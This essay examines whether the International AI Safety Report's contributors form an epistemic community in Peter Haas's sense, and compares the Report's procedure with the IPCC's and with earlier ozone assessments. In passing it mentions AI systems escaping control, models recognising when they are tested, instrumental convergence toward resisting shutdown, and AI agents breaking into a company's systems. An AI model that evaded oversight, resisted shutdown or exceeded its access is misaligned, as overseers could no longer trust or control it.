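Governments can adopt a single expert account of AI's risks only if the experts share one. The International AI Safety Report credits over 100 experts, but people can contribute to the same document without agreeing about much. Around 1990, the political scientist Peter Haas developed a theory of when experts speak as a group and how such a group can change what governments want. He called these groups epistemic communities ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge).

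### Haas's four tests

Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an "authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge" within it. The members can come from different disciplines, but they have four things in common:

- Their principled beliefs are the values that give them a reason to act.
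- Their causal beliefs are about what produces the problem, and so about which policies would lead to which results.
- Their notions of validity are the standards by which they judge evidence. The members set these standards themselves.
- Their common policy enterprise is a set of practices aimed at a set of problems, presumably because they think people will be better off as a result.

Suppose a group of lung specialists think that the state should prevent avoidable deaths, that people smoke less when cigarettes cost more, and that long-term studies of large populations are the best evidence. If they also spend years advising finance ministries on tobacco tax, they meet all four tests.

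Haas's definition of an epistemic community doesn't require its members to be right or to agree about everything. He is interested in their political influence and warns that a consensus isn't necessarily true. He expects intense internal debates, but expects them to end in a new consensus. The communities in his special issue were fairly small.

### How experts change what governments want

Haas's mechanism starts with uncertainty. A government may depend on what other states decide, or may be able to estimate only some of the consequences of its actions. Officials often don't notice how little they understand until a crisis disrupts their routines. They then need someone to explain how the process works, because raw data and guesses about other states' intentions can't explain it.

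Experts who can supply the explanation become more important. They tell officials what causes the problem and how it connects with other problems, and they may draft policies or rule some out. They can also help a government work out what its interests are. This is the boldest part of the theory, since it means experts can change a government's goals as well as its methods.

Experts have more lasting influence if they gain posts in national ministries and international secretariats, because a minister can stop listening to an adviser at any time. In those posts, they can apply their account of the problem to everyday decisions. Policies spread when members of the community press several governments for similar policies, or when a government they have persuaded influences others. The institutions they helped to build can keep cooperation going after the balance of power that supported it has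 changed.

Environmental policy had many posts to fill. Haas reports that 118 countries set up agencies for the environment and natural resources between 1972 and 1982. The closest equivalents for AI are the government safety institutes, and Britain's employs most of the Report's secretariat.

Haas accepts that governments sometimes consult experts only to justify a decision they have already made, or to have someone to blame if it goes wrong. But he argues that such experts may still steer policy towards goals the politicians never intended. He also accepts that powerful states limit what any group of experts can achieve.

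### The Mediterranean case

Haas developed the theory from a study of Mediterranean pollution, *Do regimes matter?* (1989). In 1975 the countries around the Mediterranean adopted a joint action plan under the United Nations Environment Programme. These countries included Israel and several Arab states, as well as Greece and Turkey, so friendly relations don't explain their cooperation.

Many people in the region had thought of marine pollution mainly as oil from ships. Ecologists also blamed sewage, factory waste and farm chemicals washed down by rivers. A government that accepted their explanation would have to regulate its own cities and industries as well as passing tankers. In 1980 the countries agreed a protocol on pollution from land.

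Haas found that the action plan had given power to these experts, who then redirected their governments towards new objectives. Algeria's leaders, for example, had seen pollution control as a threat to industrial growth, but the country came to support the plan as the experts gained influence in its administration. The experts worked together across borders, and national policies became more alike.

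Governments created the plan first, and the plan then strengthened the experts. The Report also began with an agreement between governments, so its official origin doesn't rule out that it could strengthen experts in a similar way.

According to Haas, several other groups of natural scientists allied with the ecologists, sharing some but not all of their causal beliefs and policy concerns. An epistemic community can therefore lead a larger group of scientists who don't belong to it, and someone who saw only the list of participants could easily mistake the whole alliance for the community.

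### Interest groups, professions and coalitions

Haas separates epistemic communities from other groups by asking which beliefs their members share.

| | Shared causal beliefs | No shared causal beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared principled beliefs** | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
| **No shared principled beliefs** | Disciplines and professions | Legislators, government agencies and bureaucratic coalitions |

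In the management of whaling, whaling companies had an economic interest, environmentalists lobbied for a cause, and cetologists, the scientists who study whales, formed the epistemic community. Haas distinguishes these groups by what they would do if new evidence undermined their views of cause and effect. He expects an interest group to keep arguing and an epistemic community to withdraw from the debate.

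Members of a profession share knowledge and methods but not a political purpose. Economists as a whole are a profession, while Keynesian economists, who share a view of how governments should manage demand, could be an epistemic community. AI researchers are also a profession, and agreement among them about how language models work wouldn't make them an epistemic community in Haas's sense.

An advocacy coalition is a looser alliance of officials, campaigners, journalists and researchers who want similar policies. Haas complains that most studies of such networks don't identify the members' causal beliefs or show how much influence the networks have. An epistemic community can belong to a coalition, but its influence is supposed to come from its knowledge.

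### Cohesion and bargaining

Haas's definition suggests that a group either is or isn't an epistemic community. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, treats it as a matter of degree and expects more cohesive groups to have more influence. She proposes four measures of cohesion: how a group selects and trains its members, how often and how well they meet, their professional norms, and their common culture. A group can be weak on some of these and still be an epistemic community.

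Her example of a strong culture is the ambassadors whom member states send to the EU. Their governments instruct them to bargain, but they tend to look for agreement and then persuade those governments to accept it. Senior military officials in Brussels go further. If their instructions conflict with an existing consensus, they often skip the meeting and send a deputy to read the instructions out.

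Cross also considers experts whom governments bring together, as the British government did for the Report. She thinks whether such a group becomes an epistemic community depends on whether its members take it beyond their official task. For instance, the US government originally selected the arms control experts whom Adler (1992) treats as an epistemic community in *The emergence of cooperation*. That community consisted of several factions with common ground against their rivals, so a group can qualify despite serious internal divisions. High rank isn't enough, though. Cross (2015) concludes in *The Limits of Epistemic Communities* that two EU security bodies, the European Defence Agency and the EU Intelligence Analysis Centre, are not epistemic communities, although they consist of high-level experts.

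Other critics doubt the mechanism. Sebenius (1992), in *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, describes an epistemic community as a coalition of "believers" that tries to grow until it can get its policy adopted. Its experts change which agreements governments think are possible, but governments still have to bargain over the terms, and Haas's approach has almost no theory of bargaining.

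Two rival governments might both refuse to limit the training of advanced AI because each fears losing its lead. If scientists then persuaded them that a system that escaped control would harm the leader as much as the follower, both might come to prefer an agreement to none. The scientists still couldn't tell them which country should stop first or how much computing power each should keep, because those terms would depend on what each side could threaten or offer.

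Ronald Krebs, another critic Cross discusses, accepts that experts may dominate technical questions, such as the consequences of pollution, but doubts that leaders often learn about basic political issues from them. His objection is serious for AI, because some governments regard AI mainly as a contest for economic and military advantage. Governments can also object to who gives the advice. The United States voted against the UN's scientific panel as an overreach of the UN's mandate, and better evidence about loss of control wouldn't have answered that objection.

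### What the Report's contributors share

**Principled beliefs.** Nearly all the contributors presumably want to prevent serious harm from AI, but most other people do too, so this can't distinguish a community. The contributors' priorities differ much more. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, both senior advisers, have warned publicly that AI could lead to human extinction. Deborah Raji and Emma Strubell, who helped write the 2025 Report, have concentrated on bias and energy use. These concerns are compatible, but a government with limited money has to rank them, and nothing suggests that the contributors would rank them the same way.

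**Causal beliefs.** The 2025 Report states that its experts disagree on several questions, "minor and major", about the capabilities, risks and mitigation of general-purpose AI. Some of these disagreements are compatible with shared causal beliefs. Two people can agree that an AI system could help a novice make a pathogen while disagreeing about how much the need for laboratory skill would hinder the novice.

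Other disagreements are more fundamental. Arvind Narayanan has been a senior adviser since the first edition, and Sayash Kapoor helped write the 2025 Report. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change society because organisations had to adapt to them. They doubt that developers can prevent most misuse by making models refuse requests, because a harmful request often looks harmless without its context. For example, a request for a persuasive email could come from a salesman or a fraudster. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most of the defences elsewhere, such as in email filters.

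Russell has long argued that the danger comes from how developers build AI. In his view, a sufficiently capable machine that pursues a fixed objective will cause harm if people have specified the objective badly, so developers must change the design. He and Narayanan differ over what would cause a catastrophe and who is best placed to prevent one. Both can accept the Report because it covers safeguards in models and the resilience of society without favoring either.

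This matters because governments often need experts to agree on causes before they can agree on rules. In the nineteenth century, scientists disagreed about whether cholera came from a microbe or from foul air. According to Cross, governments could adopt international sanitary guidelines only after scientists settled the question in the 1890s. Haas notes that when experts split into factions and the evidence is ambiguous, politicians tend to settle the issue on political grounds.

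**Notions of validity.** Of all the tests, the contributors come closest to passing this one. The Report relies on a common set of methods, including evaluations of what models can do, experiments that compare people working with and without AI, and databases of incidents. Its writers acknowledge common weaknesses, such as models recognising when they are being tested. They still disagree about how much artificial experiments reveal about real-world behaviour. A profession can also share standards of evidence, so passing this test alone wouldn't make the contributors an epistemic community.

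**A common policy enterprise.** The Report can't recommend policies, so its text is poor evidence of which policies its contributors want. In their other work, Bengio favours an international agreement on AI, while Narayanan and Kapoor argue against policies that try to keep powerful models in few hands. If we defined the enterprise more loosely, as informing governments about the risks of AI, everyone who worked on the Report would share it, but only because they had agreed to do that job.

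The panel looks somewhat more cohesive on Cross's measures. Its senior advisers barely changed between the last two editions. Cross also asks whether members have worked together elsewhere, and several contributors have met again on the UN panel or while drafting the EU's Code of Practice. Another measure is whether members produce more than their official role requires, and the team added two Key Updates that weren't in the original plan. But the contributors include computer scientists, economists and lawyers, who don't share the same training. Cross would want interviews to find out whether they also meet informally and think of themselves as a group.

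### The AI safety community

A smaller group within the panel fits Haas's description better. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that several overlapping groups have merged into an "AI safety epistemic community". Some of its founding ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Others come from longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority, and from the study of risks that could end humanity.

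Ahmed and colleagues examined four places where this community forms and spreads its ideas: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, AI safety research, and prize competitions. A student might read about extinction risk on a forum, get advice about a career in AI safety, enter an essay competition on the subject and then join a research group. By then the student would have learned what the community considers important, what it counts as evidence and whom it respects. Members of the community have since moved into AI companies, universities and policy organisations. This is close to the step in Haas's mechanism where experts gain positions.

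This is a fairly critical interpretation of the community's culture, and it doesn't measure how many of the Report's contributors belong to that community. Many people work on AI safety without accepting longtermism, including some who came to the field from computer security or from testing software for governments. Russell and Bengio were prominent computer scientists long before they took up AI safety, and agreeing with the community about extinction doesn't necessarily make someone a member.

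The evidence of a common policy enterprise is stronger. In May 2024, the month of the Interim Report, *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. Its authors included Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Sören Mindermann, who led the writing of the Interim Report with Daniel Privitera. The paper recommended that companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and that governments set up stronger oversight. These contributors to the Report therefore endorsed a causal account and remedies that its rules would have excluded.

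Institutions and money also connect some of the contributors. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which had a staff member among the 2026 writers, has received grants from the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The foundation has also paid for much of the other research on catastrophic risks from AI. Shared funding can help a community to form, but it doesn't show that a grant changed anyone's mind, because a foundation often chooses people who already agree with it.

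### What surveys add

No survey has asked the Report's contributors these questions as a group, but surveys of the wider field show how divided it is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Asked how likely it was that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, respondents gave a median answer of 5%. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave a probability of at least 10%. Yet 68% thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

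The researchers answered in late 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since, so the percentages may be out of date. People who care about the subject may also have been more willing to reply. But a few unusual respondents could not account for a spread this wide. Someone who puts the risk near zero and someone who puts it above 10% can hardly agree on how urgent the problem is.

A smaller survey may help explain why they disagree. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts about common arguments in AI safety. Their answers fell into two broad groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. Of the respondents, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems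 with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid being switched off.

That idea is basic to the AI safety community's explanation of loss of control. If most experts haven't come across it, the community's causal beliefs can't be those of the whole profession. The least concerned respondents also tended to be the least familiar with the arguments, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement would remain if everyone knew them.

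### Three possible answers

The simplest answer, that all the contributors form one epistemic community, seems hard to defend. The best argument for it is Adler's finding that such a community can consist of factions. Hinton and Narayanan may belong to two factions that agree governments need reliable evidence about AI, against rivals who think the state should leave the technology alone. But Adler's factions shared a policy idea, nuclear arms control. Wanting reliable evidence is not much of a policy, and the contributors disagree about what governments should do with it.

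Another possibility is that a smaller AI safety community works within a mixed panel. This would resemble the Mediterranean case, where other scientists worked with the ecologists without sharing all their beliefs. It would explain why some contributors have recommended policies together while others have argued for a different approach. The 2026 Report narrowed its focus to the frontier, keeping loss of control and dropping bias and the environment, as one would expect if that community had influence. This is weak evidence, however, because Bengio also wanted to avoid duplicating the UN panel, and because he has authority over the scope, the change could reflect his own preferences rather than a community's.

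The Report could also be a forum where several communities meet and none leads. Labour economists, security researchers and AI safety researchers would each bring their own causal beliefs and standards, and the Report would present the results side by side. This fits the way the Report often describes disagreements without settling them, but fits less well with its unequal treatment of subjects in 2026, when some specialists lost their sections.

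The most plausible of these answers is that the mixed panel contains a smaller epistemic community, but the evidence for this is who the contributors are and what they have written elsewhere. Haas's method is more demanding, because a researcher would have to identify the members, establish what they believed from their early publications, speeches and testimony, and then trace those beliefs through the decisions that followed.

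For the Report, that would mean comparing successive drafts with the comments on them. If a smaller community leads, its members' wording on loss of control and weapons should survive other contributors' objections more often than other contributors' wording survives theirs. If the Report is a forum, a good objection should change the text no matter who makes it. If all the contributors are becoming one community, those from outside AI safety should start recommending the same measures as the others in their own work. Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* less than three months after the 2025 Report, so this hadn't happened in their case.

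A new chair would provide another test. If someone from outside AI safety replaced Bengio and the list of risks quickly went back to thirteen, the narrower list probably reflected Bengio's judgement. If the new chair wanted to widen the list but it stayed at eight, the writers and advisers would look much more like a community with a view of its own.

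## How the Report's procedure differs from the IPCC's

Whether a government endorses or ignores a report depends partly on its own role in producing it. Governments can do either, regardless of whether the experts agree. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the International AI Safety Report both summarise existing research and avoid recommending policies. But governments agree on the wording of an IPCC report's summary line by line, whereas no government has to approve any of the Report's wording.

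### How the IPCC makes an assessment

Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), set up the IPCC in 1988. Its members are governments, not scientists, and there are now 195 of them. According to the IPCC's *Principles and Procedures*, any member country of the UN or the WMO can join, and the members take all major decisions in plenary sessions.

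The IPCC's sixth assessment ran from 2015 to 2023. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues report in *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* that it had more than 700 selected authors and about 8,000 pages. Its three main volumes covered the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to limit it. The seventh assessment is due to end in 2029 or 2030.

Under the IPCC's procedures (2013), governments have a say from the start. A scoping meeting of experts and officials drafts an outline, and the member governments then decide whether to produce the report and agree on its scope, schedule and budget. Even the outline can be politically contested. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, based partly on watching plenary sessions between 2014 and 2022, reports that oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed the term "fossil fuel" in an outline.

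Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors. An elected bureau chooses among the nominees and can add other experts known for their work. The bureau must aim for a range of scientific views and normally for at least two authors from developing countries.

The IPCC sends the first draft to outside experts, who normally have eight weeks to comment. Governments and experts then review a second draft for at least eight weeks. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who take no part in writing it and check that the authors have properly considered every substantive comment. Once the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

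At the end of the IPCC's process, governments "accept" the report's long chapters, which means they consider them comprehensive and balanced without having discussed each line. They "approve" the Summary for Policymakers, the short text that most officials and journalists read, after discussing it line by line.

An approval session usually lasts a week. Delegates propose changes to a sentence, and the authors say whether the new wording still fits the evidence. If a few delegations remain unhappy, they meet the authors in a "huddle". A larger dispute goes to a contact group, co-chaired by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. If that fails too, the governments can record the disagreement or delete the sentence.

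*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) says the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the consensus. De Pryck's account suggests that this veto works better against bad additions than against deletions. The philosopher John Broome, an author in 2014, recalled that governments had nearly removed a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, the delegates became more cooperative, and the two sides agreed the next day, but authors can't make that threat over every sentence.

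### Confidence and likelihood

The IPCC also has rules for how authors express uncertainty. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out two scales. Confidence is a judgement in words, from "very low" to "very high". As the IPCC's *Technical Summary* explains, it combines the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence with the degree of agreement. Likelihood is a probability, and each term has a fixed range:

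| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC used both scales in its 2013 volume on physical science when it reported, with "medium confidence", that 1983–2012 was "likely" the warmest thirty-year period in the Northern Hemisphere for 1,400 years. "Likely" means that the authors put the probability at 66% or more, and "medium confidence" describes the basis for that estimate. Nobody kept thermometer records for most of those centuries, so scientists reconstruct the temperatures from tree rings, ice cores and similar traces, and the reconstructions differ. An official can see from the two terms that the period was probably the warmest and that better reconstructions might change the estimate.

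The International AI Safety Report has no such scale. Bengio and colleagues write that general-purpose AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", but they attach no probability to "likely", so one reader may take it to mean 60% and another 95%. They instead convey uncertainty by listing gaps in the evidence in each section of the 2026 Report and by including four OECD scenarios for 2030 in the chapter on capabilities, which range from stagnation to faster progress.

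Likelihood terms would be hard to use for most AI risks because there is no long record from which to estimate probabilities. Confidence terms would be easier because they require only a judgement about evidence and agreement. Many statements about loss of control would presumably get "low confidence" because experts disagree widely about it. A minister could easily take that to mean that the risk is small, when it means that the evidence is thin or disputed.

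### What the Report copied

In a post on his website, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) described the project as "inspired" by the IPCC and mentioned the project's panel of experts from 30 nations. The panel resembles the IPCC's system of national nominations, but its members only comment on the Report, whereas IPCC governments nominate people to write the assessment.

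The Report also shares the IPCC's neutrality on policy, its reliance on existing research and its two rounds of review. Most other features differ.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | UN body that the WMO and UNEP set up in 1988 | British commission that other governments endorsed at Bletchley |
| Funder | Mainly voluntary contributions from governments | Mainly the British government, which provides the secretariat |
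| Membership | 195 governments | Nominees of 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN (2026) |
| Choice of scope | Governments agree on the outline | The chair decides, within the subject set at Bletchley |
| Author selection | An elected bureau chooses, largely from nominations | The chair chooses |
| Government role | Comment on drafts, accept the chapters, approve the summary line by line | Nominees comment on drafts |
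| Uncertainty language | Defined scales for confidence and likelihood | Ordinary language, with some forecasts and scenarios |
| Review comments | Public, with the authors' replies | Not public |
| Frequency | Every five to seven years, with special reports in between | About once a year, with two Key Updates in 2025 |
| Industry sources and preprints | Priority for peer-reviewed work; company reports allowed after a quality check; no blogs | No requirement of peer review; an asterisk marks sources with industry ties |

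The Report and the IPCC use different sources partly because their fields differ. Much of the evidence about advanced AI comes from the companies that build it, and researchers often publish without waiting for peer review. According to Bommasani, the Report's writers choose sources for their originality, their impact, and how open they are about methods, limitations and opposing views. The Report puts an asterisk next to a reference if an AI company published it or if most of its authors work for one. Of the first fifty references in the 2026 Report, 33 have an asterisk. That figure is unusually high because many of them document products that the Report lists as examples.

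The asterisks also understate the industry's share. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, has no asterisk, although most of its authors worked at Google. The *Nature* paper on AlphaFold 3, which came largely from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, has none either. The writers seem to apply the mark mainly to work published outside journals and conferences, although they define it differently.

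The Interim Report illustrates the difference in government power. Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, objected in a dissent quoted by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin that the report's language could make humanity's outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, which might weaken its effect on policymakers. At an IPCC approval session, Ireland could have held up the wording of the summary until the authors and the other delegations found a version it could accept. Bengio instead kept the wording he thought right, the objection appeared alongside it, and the Irish government remained uncommitted to that wording.

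*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) describes the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, which resembles the Report more closely than the IPCC does. The committee has scientists from 31 countries. Governments supply it with data and review its drafts but don't approve them. Pouget and colleagues doubt that this arrangement would work as well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids safety standards and the economic benefits of the technology. The UN General Assembly also acknowledges the committee's findings in resolutions, which it doesn't do for the Report's.

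### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

*Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash et al., 2003) argued that scientific information is more likely to influence policy if the people concerned see it as salient, credible and legitimate. Information is salient if it bears on the decisions they face, credible if its evidence and arguments are scientifically sound, and legitimate if its producers were unbiased and treated people with different values and interests fairly. The paper also found that efforts to improve one of these qualities often weaken another.

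The main benefit of line-by-line approval is legitimacy. Each government has had a chance to object, so none can easily claim later that foreign scientists imposed the findings on it. De Pryck describes a widespread expectation that governments won't reopen an approved statement in other negotiations, especially the UN climate talks. The expectation isn't legally binding, and it commits governments only to the wording. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming, then had the minutes record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings.

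Still, the United States had to put its reservation on the public record. A government that wants to distance itself from the International AI Safety Report doesn't have to do anything. For whatever reason, the United States had no nominee on the panel for the 2026 edition, and it didn't have to dispute any of the findings. The 2026 disclaimer does not commit governments to the text, and it adds that the Report doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair or of any individual writer or adviser.

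Approval takes time and can also somewhat reduce credibility and salience. Observers of the IPCC have described governments weakening statements with vague terms and caveats. In 2014 several governments didn't want a graph of emissions by countries' income group in the summary on limiting climate change, because it might affect the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement. Some authors complained that the result was a summary by policymakers instead of for them. A small group of countries generally dominates the approval sessions, so approval doesn't guarantee governments equal influence.

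If governments had to approve the AI report's summary, the most serious loss might be its statements about who is responsible. According to De Pryck, researchers have found that the language governments agree on tends to avoid implicating particular actors or sectors. The 2026 Report says that AI developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves and may feel pressure to put speed ahead of managing risks. A government with leading developers on its territory would have good reason to object to that sentence, and the approved version might mention only "challenges in the AI ecosystem". The summary could then commit nearly every government to an account of the harms but leave out who should prevent them, which is a large part of defining a problem.

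Loss of control would be another difficult subject. Bommasani accepts the criticism that the IPCC's search for consensus can push extreme possibilities aside, because experts agree more easily on quantified expected outcomes. He adds that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. The Report can describe such a disagreement at length because nobody has to approve the description.

The Report's independence helps its credibility, but the IPCC's process is more open. Anyone can look up an objection to an IPCC chapter and see how the authors answered it. With the Report, outsiders can't tell whether the writers rejected a company's comment or quietly accepted it, or whether one group of experts usually prevailed. Publishing the comments and replies after each edition would make the Report more open without giving governments more power over the text.

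### Two proposals

Pouget and colleagues drew on a July 2024 workshop, held while Bengio's team was still working on the first full edition. They concluded that no single body could be quick, rigorous, inclusive and politically influential at once, and proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over several years, covering benefits as well as risks, with governments as closely involved as they are in the IPCC. Independent scientists would produce a narrower one on advanced AI at least once a year, and governments would do little more than endorse its questions.

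In Cash's terms, the UN report would supply legitimacy, and the scientists' annual report would supply credibility and up-to-date evidence. The UN could formally request the annual report as a contribution to its own work. Pouget and colleagues warned against tying the two reports too closely, because a dispute at the UN could then delay the scientists.

The annual report would need a permanent institution to run it, but none of the candidates has taken over from Britain. The national AI safety institutes had the expertise but represented few countries, most of them wealthy. The OECD had long produced annual technical reports, but China isn't a member and many countries see it as a rich nations' club. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, was more independent but depended on funding for individual projects.

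Governments have so far adopted only part of this plan. They created a UN panel with a broad scope, but they don't approve its text. Pouget and colleagues had advised against a purely scientist-led process at the UN. They thought it could dilute the material on risk without gaining the legitimacy that the UN's wide membership can provide. Scientists now control two international assessments of AI, and there is still no international assessment whose wording governments have negotiated.

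Bommasani, who has helped write the Report, sees a different gap, which is that scientists have no process for working out what they agree on. He calls the Report the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy and thinks it should stay that way, but he wants the NeurIPS conference, which drew over 16,000 people in 2024, to provide that process. It could start with a standing working group, a special track for papers trying to reconcile conflicting evidence, and debates accompanied by surveys of its members.

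He suggests starting with questions that depend heavily on technical knowledge, such as which tests of AI models are good enough for regulators to rely on and where to set the thresholds that decide which models a law covers. President Biden's executive order on AI set its threshold at 10^26 computing operations used in training, but researchers disagree about whether computing power is a reasonable guide to risk.

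This could help with the lack of a shared expert account. If experts had to argue until they had narrowed their differences over causes and remedies, governments would have something clearer to adopt, but the process would do little to make them adopt it. Bommasani counts a process as legitimate if the participants are experts and other scientists can easily join. Cash and colleagues' broader definition includes fairness to everyone with a stake in the result, and NeurIPS has no role for governments. The conference also depends on AI companies for much of its funding. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can deal with that, but a government that disliked the findings would still bring it up.

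### Whether AI moves too fast for an IPCC

The usual argument against copying the IPCC is that AI would change before governments had finished approving the text. The IPCC's two main review periods together last at least fourteen weeks. The 2026 Report came out about nine weeks after its cut-off date for evidence.

The IPCC's rules also restrict late additions. After governments accept a report, authors can make only minor edits and the changes needed to match the approved summary. The error-correction procedure excludes anything that became known after the literature cut-off date. Bengio, by contrast, could add a note about OpenAI's o3 model to the front of the 2025 Report because he didn't need anyone's approval.

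Short updates could make up for the slowness of the main report, and Bengio's team published two Key Updates in 2025. Buck and colleagues note that people often suggest shorter and more frequent reports for the IPCC too. But the updates have been irregular so far. None appeared in the eight months after the 2026 Report, although OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during that time.

Governments also can't easily approve updates, since each would need its own negotiation. AI tools might speed up the literature search, but Buck and colleagues think much of the IPCC's value comes from the discussions in which researchers and then governments reach a common position. Even a policy on how the IPCC uses AI would need the consensus of its member governments.

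The argument about speed is convincing for evidence on what AI systems can do, which goes out of date within months. It is much weaker for the definition of the problem, because the Report has used the same three categories of risk since May 2024. Governments could negotiate a few pages every several years on what kinds of harm AI causes, how those harms arise and who is responsible, while scientists update the evidence as needed. The chair did shorten the list of risks within the categories in 2026, a change that governments would have had to agree to under the IPCC's rules.

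## What earlier assessments did to problem definitions

Scientists assessed the ozone layer, the climate and biodiversity for governments long before anyone proposed doing the same for AI. In each case, governments had to settle what was wrong, what caused it and who should act, and enough time has passed to see how well their answers lasted. The effort on ozone went best. In *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, Andersen, Rockström and colleagues (2025) credit the 1987 treaty with starting the ozone layer's recovery.

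### Ozone: a treaty before the explanation

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer and damage crops. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, rise to the ozone and release chlorine, which destroys it. The idea got little publicity until they presented it at a large chemistry conference that September. In 1978 the United States banned non-essential uses of CFCs in spray cans, although scientists still disputed the models behind the ban.

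The chemistry was hard to model. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) notes that at least 240 chemical and light-driven processes occur in the stratosphere, and that most models included about 150 or fewer. The results also depended heavily on how fast CFC emissions were assumed to grow. The projected harm to public health was 90% greater with emissions growth of 2.5% a year than with 1.2%.

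In March 1985 governments agreed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer but not to cut their use of ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. By then, six organisations had each commissioned their own assessment of the science, and industry emphasised the differences between them. Robert Watson, an atmospheric physicist at NASA, was already trying to address this, and he persuaded the researchers to write a single international assessment, which came out in 1986.

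The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. Early that year the chair of the negotiations, Winfried Lang, had said that a cut of 10–20% over the next decade was the most anyone could expect. The treaty required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase them out. Grundmann (2002) points out in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists* that scientists had no generally accepted explanation of the ozone hole when governments signed.

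CFC manufacturers had resisted regulation for years, partly by arguing that there were no affordable alternatives. According to Grundmann, the alternatives reached the market only after governments forced producers to give up CFCs. But DuPont, the largest producer, had endorsed international limits in 1986, and other firms followed. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, therefore thinks that regulation forcing new technology is only part of the explanation. The problem suited a technological solution, which gave a central role to the companies that could supply one.

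### Consensus or interpretation

Haas credits much of this to an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers. They collected the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped both write their policies. He considers their influence on the United States and DuPont their most important success, because it changed the circumstances in which every other government and company had to decide.

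This explanation is somewhat circular, because a community that includes a negotiator is almost bound to have influenced the negotiations. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* takes its list of members from Haas, and the list includes Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, as well as Rowland, Molina and Watson.

The political scientist Karen Litfin offered a different explanation in *Ozone discourses* (1994), which emphasises "knowledge brokers", the intermediaries who interpret research for policymakers. As Hughes (2024) summarises the argument in *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics*, scientists helped to frame the problem at first, but many were reluctant to judge what their findings meant for society. Once they had published, anyone could use the findings, and power went to whoever interpreted them most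 effectively. An official could present the same model run as a few per cent less ozone or as a number of extra skin cancers, and ministers would probably react very differently. Litfin concluded that the account that came to dominate limited which policies negotiators could consider.

Grundmann goes further and doubts that an epistemic community existed before the joint assessments. He sees instead a few scientists who were willing to campaign. Rowland first demanded a ban on CFCs in spray cans, and many colleagues considered him an extremist in the 1970s and early 1980s. The discovery of the ozone hole made him more credible, and he then called for a general ban. American environmental groups also took the campaign abroad, and were so effective in Britain that the British government asked the US State Department to restrain them.

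The order of events supports Litfin and Grundmann over Haas, because the treaty came before the ozone hole was explained. If scientific agreement had been the main cause, the treaty should have come afterwards. Still, the single assessment deprived opponents of an argument they had used for years, and the campaigners needed published research. The dispute matters for the International AI Safety Report because it affects who should be seen as influential. Haas's account suggests the contributors, while Litfin's suggests the officials and advisers who interpret the 220 pages for ministers.

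### Climate: governments took the diagnosis

The climate scientists at first acted much as Haas would expect. In 1985, 89 people from 29 countries met at Villach in Austria, confirmed the warming trend and called for political action. Two United Nations agencies and a federation of scientific bodies then set up a group of seven experts to advise on policy. In 1988, a conference of 341 delegates in Toronto called on industrialised countries to cut their emissions by 20% by 2005.

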